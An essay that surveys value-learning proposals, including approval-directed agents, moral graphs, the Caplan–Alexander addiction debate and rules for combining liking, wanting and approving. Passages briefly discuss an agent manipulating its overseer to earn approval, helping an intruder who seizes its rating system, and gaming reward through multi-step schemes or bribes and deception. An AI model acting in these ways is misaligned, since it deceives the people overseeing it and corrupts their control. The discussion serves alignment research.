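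An ordinary value learner searches for the outcome that scores best on its reward function. An approval-directed agent only needs to predict the overseer's view of its next action, so gaps in its starting examples matter less. Suppose the woman's assistant is planning her birthday and none of its examples concern cake. Its guess about cake may be poor, but it can ask her, and she would probably rate asking highly. A system that can detect its own uncertainty can ask questions to fill many of the gaps that a fixed set of approved examples would leave.

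Christiano also expected such an agent's failures to be mild. If the overseer is tired and rates actions carelessly, the agent does a careless job. A system that pursues a badly specified goal may instead work against its user and hide the problem.

The overseer's ratings have to show how much worse one action is than another. Suppose an agent can drive across a bridge or take a detour. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If she always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so the agent crosses. If she instead rates a needless detour 0.999, because it wastes only a few minutes, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.999 and the agent takes it.

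Like a rating of 1 or 0, a single approved example doesn't show how close the decision was. Someone who thinks approval is enough therefore has a good reason to collect graded ratings, including ratings of the options people turned down.

An agent that tried to maximise the approval it eventually received could also do so by changing the overseer. The woman's assistant might talk her out of her diet and then buy the biscuits with her approval. *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026), which builds on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, explains how Christiano's design avoids this. The agent judges each plan by the approval of the overseer as she is now, and she would disapprove of a plan to manipulate her, even if she would approve of it once it had worked.

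The protection is weaker in the version that learns from examples, because someone could enter ratings for past actions. If the agent expects an intruder to seize the rating system and approve of whatever helped him, it may help him. To prevent this, Christiano proposed defining approval as the rating the overseer would give if the action did not happen, and keeping each action too small to contain a whole takeover.

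A more recent method in the same family is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed in an interview with Filan (2025). MONA trains a system to choose each action by a person's sense of whether the action is generally good, which leaves looking ahead to the person. It aims to prevent multi-step schemes that earn reward in ways nobody intended.

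### Consequences that the overseer cannot foresee

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it expects the overseer to rate it highly, so it may choose a worse action over a good one whose benefits she can't see. According to Christiano, the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever is less capable, the agent or the overseer. She may also approve of an action that turns out badly for reasons she couldn't have known. His remedy was to make the overseer more capable as the agent improved, mainly by giving her other agents as assistants.

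*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a procedure for this. One learning algorithm proposes an action, and in 99% of cases the machine takes it. In the remaining 1%, a second algorithm may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator judges whether the proposal was good, and both algorithms receive a score of plus or minus 1. Other approval-directed agents can help the operator look for faults. These helpers are more cautious because the second algorithm can challenge every action they propose. The operator judges at most about 1% of the machine's actions, but both algorithms learn to choose outputs as if they would always be scored.

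The 2026 post on approval-directed agents rejects Christiano's methods for strengthening the overseer but keeps the basic idea, and it names two unsolved problems without offering a solution to either. First, a useful machine would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far more than people could check, so it would need a learned imitation of the overseer, and the imitation's judgments might differ from hers. Second, the imitation would be as ignorant as the overseer. If the machine were inventing new nanotechnology, neither of them could judge an idea that she didn't understand.

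Christiano's reply therefore holds only where a person, with whatever help she has, can follow the consequences of an action. That is a serious limit for a machine doing advanced science. It matters less for the everyday pleasures that approved examples might miss, because most adults know roughly what happens when they eat cake. The exception is a pleasure someone has never tried, since she has to approve or disapprove of it without knowing how much she would like it.

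### Letting people say which of their preferences should win

Stuart Armstrong, who works on value learning, has proposed a way to handle preferences that conflict within one person. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) summarises the method. It first collects "partial preferences", which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, together with the picture of the world the person had in mind when making them. These include preferences about things like dessert, as well as meta-preferences, which are about one's own preferences or how a machine should infer and combine them. The method sorts the preferences by level and works from the top down, updating its own procedure after each level. It ends with a single function that scores whole histories of the world.

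For instance, the man in the canteen prefers cake when he is standing at the counter and fruit when he is planning his week. With equal weights, the two preferences might cancel out. But if he also prefers that his plans override his impulses, the method would apply that preference first and use it to set the weights, so fruit would win. If he also believed that no plan should stop him from having cake on a friend's birthday, the method would make an exception.

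This improves on a plain set of approved examples because the man doesn't have to endorse his pleasures one at a time. A single meta-preference can protect a whole class of them, including some he would be embarrassed to put in a demonstration.

It also relies on people having sensible meta-preferences. The 2019 commentary is sympathetic to Armstrong's aims but warns that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. They may also give different answers to much the same question. A religious believer who is confident that faith and truth can't conflict may answer no to "Do you want to doubt your faith?" and yes to "Do you want to learn the truth?" Both wants are about the believer's own beliefs, so it isn't clear that either belongs on a higher level.

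In the discussion below the commentary, one participant suggested a remedy in which the machine would find every reasonable interpretation of what a person has said, invent cases on which the interpretations disagree, and ask about those cases until few interpretations remain. Another replied that people contradict themselves about unfamiliar cases and sometimes answer to protect their self-image. The remedy seems good enough for desserts, since the man can easily say whether he would mind having cake next Friday. It is less convincing for questions about how machines should reshape society, which nobody has had to answer before.

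### A graph of values that people consider wiser

Armstrong's method concerns conflicts within one person, while Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, look for a way to combine the values of many people. They define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

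GPT-4 collected values by interviewing people about what a chatbot should consider in a difficult conversation. Participants chose one of three conversations, in which a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6th. If a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about similar choices they had made, or about a person they admired, and what they or that person had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit until satisfied. The interviews produced a card for about 97% of participants, including people who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

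Klingefjord and colleagues then had GPT-4 write stories in which a person stops choosing by one card and starts choosing by another, and asked participants whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one. Where a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old card to the new one. They call the resulting network of cards and arrows a moral graph. Each arrow applies to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

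They ranked the cards with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It gives more weight to arrows from cards that many other arrows point to. If one participant judges card A wiser than card B and another judges card D wiser than card A, the first judgement also adds to D's rank. A simple vote count would lose this information.

The study involved 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed people their own card next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% thought their card's placement was fair. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion.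 As the researchers added more judgements, it rose towards the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, though the result concerns one value in one scenario.

These results show that people accepted the process, which matters a lot if a machine is to act on their behalf. The results are weaker evidence that the values at the top are wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers say they don't yet know how much a convincing story can sway people. They could check by showing other participants a story in which the change runs the opposite way.

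A test of whether the cards apply beyond their original scenario has a similar weakness. Participants endorsed cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% of the time against 38.2%). But the software chose which cards to show each participant partly by their similarity to the participant's own card, which would tend to shrink any difference. Klingefjord and colleagues also built the graph but did not train a model on it, leaving that to later work.

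It isn't clear how much pleasure their filter would include. People eat delicious food for its own sake, so deliciousness is not merely instrumental. But a criterion counts as a value only if the person considers attending to it part of living well. A gourmet would probably think this of a biscuit's taste, but the woman who is trying to give up sugar probably wouldn't. The study can't answer this question because none of its three scenarios was about enjoyment.

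The graph can still help people who approve of too little. A person whose card is about always keeping to a plan might see another card about keeping to a plan while leaving room for treats with friends, and recognise it as wiser. The other participants would then have widened what he approves of without overruling him. The same process could work against pleasure if most participants considered restraint the wiser value.

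### Helping people reach their own considered judgement

Ludwig and colleagues start from the economics of mistakes. They write D for the choice a person makes and D* for the choice the person would make after careful thought, with all the information available at the time. They define the error as ε = D − D*.

The paper sorts existing approaches by what they assume about ε. Economists who infer preferences from people's choices, a method known as revealed preference, treat ε as close to zero. Governments and employers who nudge people, for example by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out, assume that everyone errs in the same direction. Traditional recommender systems are built on the assumption that errors average out to zero once the system has accounted for the person and the situation. None of these approaches allows for both large errors and real differences in what people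 want. Ludwig and colleagues would instead have an algorithm help each person find their own D*, a state they call reflective equilibrium, after the philosopher John Rawls's idea.

Their model for such an algorithm is a savings programme called Save More Tomorrow, in which a human adviser talked to employees about their finances. Of 315 employees approached, 286 accepted the advice offered. Those who met the adviser in the first trial made different choices, which a single default for everyone would have hidden: 28% agreed to save more immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose not to increase their savings.

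The savings example also shows how approval in general terms can mislead. In a survey, more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more. But saving more means spending less on something else, and Ludwig and colleagues imagine someone who saves by making fewer trips to see ageing parents. That person might approve of saving until they saw what it would replace. A good adviser would point this out, and an algorithm could do the same for smaller pleasures.

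It could also correct people's predictions of what they will enjoy. People tend to assume that their future tastes will resemble their current ones, which makes them too likely, for example, to buy convertibles on hot days. An assistant could remind the woman how much she enjoyed the first biscuit and how little she enjoyed the fifth. She might then approve of one biscuit and put the packet away. This is a good answer to the complaint that approval ignores liking, at least for people who are willing to reconsider.

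However, the paper describes D* both as the choice that gives the person the most utility and as the choice the person would make after careful thought. These are the same only if careful thought gives everything its proper weight, including enjoyment. Someone who believes that people undervalue their own pleasures would deny that it does.

It is also hard to know when somebody has reached reflective equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues suggest showing a small random sample of users other suggestions and framings of the decision. If their choices don't change, that is some evidence that they have reached it. They call this test imperfect. It would be least reliable for people with rigid rules, because someone who never eats sugar on principle will pass every time, even if they have never thought about the principle.

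More reflection is not always better either. Christiano worried that a person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that she was living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what she would say after a few hours of thought under normal conditions. That is a sensible way to avoid strange conclusions, but a few hours may not undo a lifelong habit of feeling guilty about treats.

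### Approving of too little

The Pomona notes include an exercise in which students think of someone who wishes to be rid of a desire but would be freer if they acted on it. One candidate is a man who grew up believing dancing is shameful. He longs to dance and loves it on the rare occasions when he does, but afterwards he wishes he had stayed at home. He would leave all those evenings out of his approved examples.

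The 2026 post on approval-directed agents gives a plausible account of how this could happen. It proposes that people feel a small pleasure when they imagine someone they admire approving of them, and that this pleasure is the source of pride in one's own character. In its example, a man admires someone honest and so takes pride in his own honesty. If he had admired someone who despised dancing, he might take pride in staying at home. A commenter on the post asked what would correct this imagined approval if it diverged from what is good. The admired person may be dead or fictional, and in any case does not know how much the man enjoys dancing.

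Defenders of approved examples have two replies. The first is that the man would come to approve of dancing if he thought about it with better information. Experiments on people's ideal preferences provide some evidence about this prediction. It is probably right about people who have never noticed what they are giving up, like the saver who stops visiting her parents, and probably wrong about people who have noticed and still disapprove.

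The other reply, as with the cake, is that it is up to the man how much his pleasure matters. This is persuasive for a personal assistant that learns from him alone, but not for a system that serves other people. If a developer trains a chatbot on examples from a few hundred careful people, or on its own published principles, every user gets the weight that those examples or principles give to pleasure, whether or not the user would approve of it.

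## The view that unendorsed wants and pleasures count in their own right

The man who grew up ashamed of dancing might think it over for years, with all the information he could ask for, and still disapprove of it. If only his approval counts, a machine acting for him should treat his dancing as worthless or bad. Some people reject this and hold that his longing to dance, or the joy he takes in it, is a reason for him to dance, whatever he thinks of it.

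People hold this view for different reasons. Some trust what a person does more than what the person says. Others care more about how the person's life feels to that person than about either. The two groups would disagree about the fifth biscuit, which the woman cutting down on sugar wants but barely enjoys.

### Choices cost something and statements are cheap

Economists usually infer what people value from their choices, and there is a good reason to do so. A man who buys another drink gives up money for it, and perhaps in time his job and his marriage. He could say he would rather be sober without giving up anything, and people may think better of him for saying it.

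The economist Bryan Caplan applies this view to addiction. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), a defence of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, he starts from the standard economic model of choice, in which constraints determine what a person can do and preferences determine what the person wants to do. Flu is a constraint, because it lowers the most that a person can walk or lift. Alcoholism, on Caplan's account, is just an unusually strong preference for alcohol. An alcoholic who loses his family has made a trade-off that most people would not make, but that does not make him irrational. Few alcoholics admit to these priorities, and Caplan thinks this is because expressing regret is an excellent way to escape punishment.

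If that is right, an alcoholic who gave a developer examples of behavior he approves of would mostly be giving excuses, and the developer would learn his values better by watching what he drinks.

Caplan uses what he calls the Gun-to-the-Head Test to tell preferences from constraints. If pointing a gun at an alcoholic would stop him drinking, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to, whereas a paralysed man could not walk even at gunpoint. Milder incentives often work too. Caplan cites research in which people bought fewer hard drugs when the price rose, and programmes that pay drug users to abstain. A blog post at Econlib (2005) describes one such programme for cocaine users, in which a larger share of the paid group than of a comparison group (11%) went eight weeks without the drug. The post treats the payment as a measure of what the drug is worth to the user, and concludes that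 addiction is a free choice.

These payments are hard to reconcile with Caplan's account, though. He himself says that a high percentage of heavy users will quit for a moderate price. If a moderate sum is enough to make them quit, it is odd that the prospect of losing a career or a family is not. One explanation is that the payment comes this week, while the loss of a family comes later, if at all. But then the user's behaviour reflects timing more than how he ranks cocaine against his family.

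### The alcoholic who goes to meetings

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has argued with Caplan about this for years. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), he describes an alcoholic who gets sober, goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, and then has a terrible day and drinks heavily. He is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. He survives and goes back to his meetings. It is hard to believe that he would do all this if his regret were only a cover for his love of drink.

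In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan replies that heavy drinkers call their drinking a disease so casually that it doesn't feel to them like deception. He adds that remorse doesn't prove illness either, since Judas felt it after betraying Jesus. Both replies seem reasonable, but neither explains the meetings. Three a week for three years is nearly 470 evenings, against one night of drinking. Anyone who believes that sacrifices reveal what people value should count those evenings too, and most of them are evidence that the person values sobriety.

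The premise that choosing means giving something up is a reason to take both wanting and approving more seriously when people make sacrifices for them, not a reason to favour wanting over approving. By Alexander's estimate, about 95% of people who see a psychiatrist outside hospital choose to go, and many of them give up time or money to have an urge reduced.

Caplan replies that if people were really divided against themselves, stickK, a website where people stake money on keeping their own resolutions, would be a technology giant, but it is tiny. This is the right sort of evidence to ask for, because people who use the site risk losing money to hold themselves to what they approve of. But people also bind themselves for free, for instance by not keeping alcohol in the house, so the size of one company is a poor measure of how often people do this.

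In his blog post *The Depression Preference*, Caplan also concedes that many alcoholics would press a button to eliminate their craving. He calls this a meta-preference and insists that the craving is still their preference. The two men therefore agree on most of the facts about such a drinker. He wants to drink, wishes he didn't, and could stop under a strong enough threat. They disagree about which of these facts should matter to someone who wants to help him.

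### Goals, urges and the strength of each

In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), Alexander proposes calling a preference a "goal" if the person would choose to have it and an "urge" if they would choose not to. He then models a decision as a contest of strength. The model is loosely based on research on lampreys, in which different parts of the brain generate rival plans and the plan with the strongest dopamine signal wins. He does not claim that this is literally true of people.

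His main example, which uses invented numbers, is an alcoholic whose wish to stay sober and look after his family has a strength of 100 and whose urge to drink has a strength of 200.

| What has changed | Staying sober | Drinking | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes a drug that weakens the craving and makes sober friends at Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
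| He has therapy, his boss threatens to fire him, he stakes $20,000 on a sober year and he reads a book on self-control | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

A value learner trained only on his drinking would infer that he valued alcohol above his family, then just below it, then above it again. Yet he never changes his mind in the story about which life he wants. His behaviour shows which desire is stronger on a given day, and that depends a good deal on his friends, his boss and his prescriptions.

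The example also shows why the Gun-to-the-Head Test is a poor guide to value. A gun adds thousands of points to the sober side. The test shows that the man can stop under a threat that he doesn't normally face, but not whether drinking does him any good. Someone with a migraine would also go to a loud party at gunpoint, but that doesn't mean she stays in a dark room because she likes the dark.

### Whether a bare urge has any weight

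In Alexander's most useful thought experiment, a machine beams rays into Caplan's head that give him an urge to slap himself in the face. He doesn't enjoy doing it or think it reasonable. He could in theory resist the urge, but he never does, and he loses his job and his friends. An assistant that learned only from his behaviour would conclude that he values slapping himself above his career, and would help him do it.

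This shows that value learning should not target wants alone. It also comes close to showing that a want has no weight of its own. The urge is strong and persistent, and he gives up a great deal to satisfy it, but if somebody destroyed the machine he would lose nothing he cares about. The addict who no longer enjoys the drug and wishes to be free of it is in much the same position. Robin Hanson, an economist whom Tomasik quotes, says that "wanting without liking is hell".

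Unlike this urge, most urges hurt when they are left unsatisfied. Alexander's later essay *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* discusses Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition that causes permanent, extreme hunger. Children who have it may steal food or take the door off a locked refrigerator, and one seventeen-year-old died after overeating at a family party. A doctor who treats such children says they describe the hunger as physical pain. An assistant that ignored unendorsed wants would keep the refrigerator locked and do nothing more. That would be a terrible mistake because it would overlook the child's suffering. A treatment that took away the hunger would help far more than food does, but it would achieve nothing if the want itself were what mattered.

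Wants can also be evidence of an underlying problem. Alexander notes that many people with post-traumatic stress disorder drink because alcohol lets them forget for a while. Some refuse help because they expect to lose the alcohol and get nothing in return. A learner that discarded the want to drink as a mere compulsion would miss the memories behind it.

Caplan could fairly object that all this makes it too easy to overrule people. He argues in the 2006 paper that describing forced psychiatric treatment as a benefit to the patient is misleading. But a rule against forcing people can protect a drinker's choices whether or not the drinks are good for him. A machine could follow a strict rule against hiding someone's whisky and still give his craving no weight when choosing his birthday present.

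### When the endorsed principle is the bad one

Caplan and Alexander also discuss a case in which a person's judgment of a want looks worse than the want itself. Caplan bets that most gay people in 1960 would have pressed a button to become straight, and that many gay teenagers would press it even now. Alexander accepts that gay people in traditional religious communities may not endorse their desires, and that those desires would then be urges under his own definition.

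Approved examples from such a man would leave out everyone he had ever loved, so a machine that learned from them might try to help him marry a woman. He and the alcoholic both wish they didn't have their desire, but the alcoholic's desire is wrecking his life, while this man's could bring him love and companionship if the people around him allowed it. To tell the two cases apart, a learner needs to know what would happen if each man acted on his desire and where his disapproval came from, and a record of approval and disapproval doesn't include either.

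The best-known argument of this kind comes from moral philosophy. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, examines how sympathy relates to what he calls bad morality, a morality whose principles he deeply disapproves of. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up among slave owners, and his conscience tells him that helping Jim is theft. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting runaways, he lies to protect Jim. He feels bad afterwards, reckons he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides to stop bothering about right and wrong.

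Bennett describes this as a conflict between Huck's principles and his sympathy, a term he uses for every sort of fellow-feeling, and he is glad that sympathy wins. A value learner that learned from what Huck endorsed would hand Jim over.

Philosophers disagree about whether Huck deserves praise. Nomy Arpaly thinks he does, because he is reluctant to betray Jim largely because he has come to see him as a person. James Montmarquet argues that he doesn't, because Huck does not believe he ought to help. Others question whether Huck's feeling is as unendorsed as Bennett claims. Twain wrote that "a sound heart & a deformed conscience" collide in the story, and on one reading Huck partly recognises that his heart has a moral claim on him. If so, careful questioning might have brought out some approval of helping Jim. Arpaly replies that her argument does not depend on getting Twain right. That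 seems correct, since a real person could be just as Bennett describes, but the story is not evidence of how common such people are.

Bennett doesn't think that people should always act on sympathy. As *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) notes, he holds that sympathy can conflict with good moralities as well as bad ones. One of his examples is a mother whose sick child clings to her in terror of the doctor. Out of sympathy, she wants to keep the child in her arms, but she judges that she should let the doctor examine him.

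Huck's feeling is better than his principles because it responds to Jim's good. A different boy might approve of loyalty but feel a strong urge to sell his friend for the reward, and nobody would say that his failure to endorse the urge gave it weight. The story is therefore strong evidence against using approval as the only guide. It gives a developer reason to record and investigate unendorsed feelings, especially those about other people, but it does not show that such feelings count merely because someone has them.

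### Preferences that help to predict a person

A learner still needs a way to decide which of a person's wants to take seriously. Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, has proposed a measure that begins with prediction rather than approval. He treats a preference as part of a model that somebody builds to understand a person. He calls a preference "competent" to the extent that modeling the person as having it helps predict what the person does across many situations.

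His example is a preference for two bananas over one, which is competent if it reliably predicts his choices. The preference would be incompetent, even if he stated it sincerely, if his answer changed with the wording of the question or the order in which he heard the arguments, and if it did not help explain any of his other preferences.

Steiner suggests one way to put a number on this. Count the bits of information that the model saves a predictor, and subtract the bits needed to describe the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman has an open packet of biscuits in front of her on 100 evenings. A predictor who knows nothing about her has to treat each evening as a coin toss, which costs one bit per evening, or 100 bits. A model on which she wants biscuits gives a 90% chance that she will eat one, and she does so on 90 evenings. The cost is then

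90 × log₂(1/0.9) + 10 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 14 + 33 = 47 bits

The model saves 53 bits. If it takes 10 bits to describe, its competence is 43.

Suppose she also goes shopping 100 times and leaves the biscuits on the shelf 90 times. A model in which she prefers not to eat sugar scores the same 43 bits on her shopping. But if she says she prefers oat biscuits to plain ones and picks each half the time, that preference saves no bits and scores −10.

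This view accepts that saying something takes little effort, without dismissing everything people say. Her disapproval of sugar shows in what she buys, so it counts. Her view on oat biscuits carries little weight because nothing she does reflects it. A preference can also count without being satisfied. Steiner says that someone who has only ever had one banana at a time may still competently prefer two, if that preference helps to explain how he has reacted to getting one. Similarly, the man who stays away from dances might slow down whenever he passes an open door with music behind it.

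Steiner acknowledges that the idea does not resolve conflicts between preferences. He wants bacon and he wants to stay slim, and both preferences help to predict what he does. In the biscuit example, the want and the disapproval come out exactly equal. Competence gives a clear answer only when nearly all the predictive value is on one side.

Competence also differs from importance, since a person can be confused about something she holds dear and entirely consistent about something trivial. Steiner nevertheless thinks there is a limit to how important anyone should consider a preference that predicts almost nothing. That is plausible for a preference about desserts, but less so for a wish that a person rarely gets the chance to act on, such as how she wants to die.

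Addiction is a harder problem for the measure. Caplan observes that people with mental disorders usually have more definite and predictable preferences than the average person, and some compulsions are more regular than anything else in a person's life. Someone who washes her hands fifty times a day is easy to predict, so a learner that weighted wants by competence would count her desire to wash heavily.

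Steiner's solution is to take account of people's meta-preferences about how a machine should model them, since people already class some of their own patterns as bias or addiction rather than real preferences. He treats competence as a step toward that. But this solution again relies largely on people's approval, which the competence measure seemed to make less important. Competence is useful for checking claims of approval and for noticing wants that nobody has mentioned.

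### What a record of choices leaves out

The argument from pleasure begins with a gap in the economic idea of preference. Some economists and psychologists distinguish "decision utility", the value an option has in a person's choices, from "experienced utility", how good or bad the result feels as the person lives through it.

Suppose the woman rates her five biscuits 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 as she eats them. The total is 21, and the first three biscuits supply 18 of it. An observer couldn't tell this from her choices, because she reached for the fifth as readily as the first. If regret then spoils her evening, it counts as a negative number. Her disapproval therefore affects the total only as far as it makes her feel bad.

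Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, makes the corresponding argument about machines. Economists and decision theorists represent a person's values with a utility function built from preferences between pairs of options. Such a preference is a black box that takes in the state of the person and the world and outputs a decision. Sotala objects that it ignores the person's inner experience, so it can't distinguish what someone both wants and likes from what they only want. What they both want and like seems more important to him.

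A test for young children shows how a choice can mislead about what someone wants, even without addiction. The child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that pointing at a tray means getting the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway and get two. A utility function fitted to their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala presumes that they were unhappy with the result, though the researchers did not report how the children reacted.

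He proposes that human values are concepts that the brain has come to associate with reward and marks partly with affect, meaning a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. A value learner could first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map the feelings attached to each concept, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. He bases the proposal mainly on liking, because wants without liking seem to him closer to compulsions. He calls the proposal a preliminary conjecture.

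Sotala's notion of liking is complicated because the pleasure of eating a biscuit differs from the feeling that comes with the thought of biscuits, which for the woman may be guilt. He counts moral intuitions among the sources of affect, and suggests that an addict's wish to quit might appear as a bad feeling about the idea of being a drug user. A map of such feelings would therefore include a good deal of approval, and could still miss the pleasure of eating the first biscuit.

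The best-known objection to pleasure as the only target is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagines a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expects that most would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had done them. Tomasik mentions the experiment while asking whether wanting or liking matters morally. He guesses that people would care less about liking if it happened without wanting and learning. If so, a life of pure pleasure would lack something. But people can refuse the machine and still think a pleasant afternoon is better than a dull one, so the objection is compatible with pleasure counting for something.

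### Training machines on signs of happiness

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building something close to this view into intelligent machines. Developers would train a model to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then use its judgements as the machine's values. They would do this training before the machine was as intelligent as a person.

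Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a machine trained on examples of smiling people might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiling faces. His point was that the machine could learn to value either happy people or the shape of a smile, since both fit the examples. A powerful machine would search for whatever scored highest by the standard it had learned, and that might be something no person would call happy.

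Hibbard replied that this assumed an absurdly poor version of his idea. By the time people could build a superintelligent machine, he argued, they could also build a recogniser of human expressions more accurate than any person, and tiny pictures of faces would not fool it.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded, because he thought a machine might understand perfectly well that its makers had meant happy people and still pursue whatever goal its training had fixed. Other people have continued the dispute. Some point out that neural networks have proved much better at learning vague human concepts from examples than Yudkowsky seemed to expect in 2008, so a network trained to recognise happiness might do it well. Others answer that a model can be accurate on ordinary faces and still give its highest score to something bizarre, because its examples included nothing bizarre.

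Hibbard's critics seem right about a machine that searches without limit for the highest score. But their objection is to how happiness is measured, not to its worth, and it applies equally to approval. Yudkowsky himself observed that a machine which formed the category of things humans approve of would naturally include bribes and deception, since those win approval too. A developer who rejects smiles as a measure because a machine could fake them should worry about thumbs-up ratings for the same reason. Both cases are reasons to avoid making any single sign of value the only thing a powerful machine pursues. An assistant that treats the woman's smile over her first biscuit as one piece of evidence among many runs very little of this risk.

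Even if a machine could recognise happiness perfectly, the surest way for it to make people happy might be to alter their brains. Sotala would let a person's existing values veto such a plan, a safeguard he takes partly from Christiano's approval-directed agents. So even a proposal that puts liking first relies on something like approval to limit what the machine may do.

None of this shows that an unendorsed pleasure counts for nothing. That would be true only if a pleasure were no benefit to a person who disowns it. If the ashamed man goes dancing on two evenings and feels equally guilty the day after each, but loves every minute of the first and feels nothing during the second, the first evening seems plainly better for him. He would probably say so too, though it might still have been better to stay at home. (Pleasure in cruelty may be an exception, since there the pleasure seems to make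 things worse.) Wanting is different, because if the woman eats two equally tasteless biscuits, craving one more than the other does not make it any better for her.

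## Learning all three components and combining them

A pleasure can be good for someone even if they don't approve of it, so a developer might want evidence of what people enjoy as well as what they approve of. The 2018 post that applied the grid of eight combinations to value learning described how to measure each component and combine the three resulting reward functions.

### Three measurements of the same situations

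The developer first lists the relevant states, such as the possible states of someone's living room, so that all the measurements cover the same states. To measure liking, the developer records people's faces on camera as they go about their lives and uses software to classify their expressions and give each state a number. To measure wanting, the developer runs inverse reinforcement learning on what people do. To measure approving, the developer asks people to rate each state numerically. The post suggests taxi drivers as another case, since researchers already infer reward functions from records of their routes.

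These numbers come in different units, so the developer rescales them to make them comparable. The post had no data of its own and recommended a small questionnaire study as the next step.

The post's three requirements for a combination rule come from other fields that combine the preferences of many people. Order-preservation, from economics, requires the combined function to rank one state above another if it scores higher on liking, wanting and approving. The veto, from constitutional law, lets approving overrule the result. Aversion to inequality, from welfare economics, means the three values should stay within a certain range of each other.

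The last requirement makes less sense within one person than it does across many people. Inequality between people matters because each of them has a life to live. A man who loves a book that he had to force himself to start likes it far more than he wanted it, but the gap leaves nobody worse off.

### The man on a diet

The post's main example is a man with a sweet tooth who is on a diet. He can see sugar and eat it, see it and resist, or never see it at all. The post compares three rules. One uses wanting alone. Another, the squared-distance rule, measures how far each component falls short of 100:

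R = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)²

Here L, W and A are the liking, wanting and approving values of a state. The best possible score is 0, and squaring penalizes one large shortfall more than several small ones with the same total.

The threshold rule works in steps. If any component is below −5, the score is the lowest of the three. If none is below −5 but approving is below 0, the score is the approving value. In all other cases the score is the average. With illustrative values for the man, the rules give these results:

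| State | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Squared-distance score | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw sugar and ate it | 8 | 9 | −7 | −28,194 | −7 |
| Saw sugar and resisted | −4 | −4 | 6 | −30,468 | −0.67 |
| Never saw sugar | 0 | 0 | 5 | −29,025 | 1.67 |

Eating the sugar ranks first under both wanting alone and the squared-distance rule, and never seeing it ranks first under the threshold rule. Resisting it ranks first, by 6 to 5, under approving alone, which the post offers as a model of how people ought to act. So every state on the list ranks first under some rule, and the man's three values don't determine which rule to use.

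The squared-distance rule is meant to penalise inequality, yet it favours the most lopsided of the three states. All the man's values are so far below the target of 100 that the shortfalls are similar, and the rule does little more than add up the components. If the target were 10, the scores would be −294 for eating, −408 for resisting and −225 for never seeing sugar, so never seeing it would win. The choice of target therefore determines what the man eats, even if a developer picked 100 only because it is a round number.

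Rescaling can also change the result. Suppose the developer adds a toothache to the list of states, and it is so much worse than anything else that fitting it onto the scale shrinks every other liking value to a quarter of its size. Eating the sugar then has a liking value of 2, and its squared-distance score drops to −29,334, below the −29,025 for never seeing sugar. The toothache has nothing to do with sugar, and one of the fairness criteria the post lists, from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, is that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a ranking.

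### Whether the threshold rule meets its own requirements

The threshold rule can give a better state a lower score, so it does not preserve order, although the post says it satisfies all three requirements. A state with the values (−4.9, −4.9, −0.1), again in the order liking, wanting, approving, scores −0.1 because nothing is below −5 and approving is slightly negative. If every component improves slightly, to (−4.5, −4.5, 0.5), approving is no longer negative, so the rule switches to the average and the score falls to −2.83.

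This affects the dieter too. A dull evening at (−4.1, −4.1, −0.1) is worse than resisting the sugar on all three components, but it would score higher, at −0.1 compared with −0.67.

A simple fix is to add 3.4 to the average whenever the rule switches to it. The average can be as low as −3.33 in those cases, so this keeps the scores above zero and restores the order. Never seeing sugar still ranks best for the dieter.

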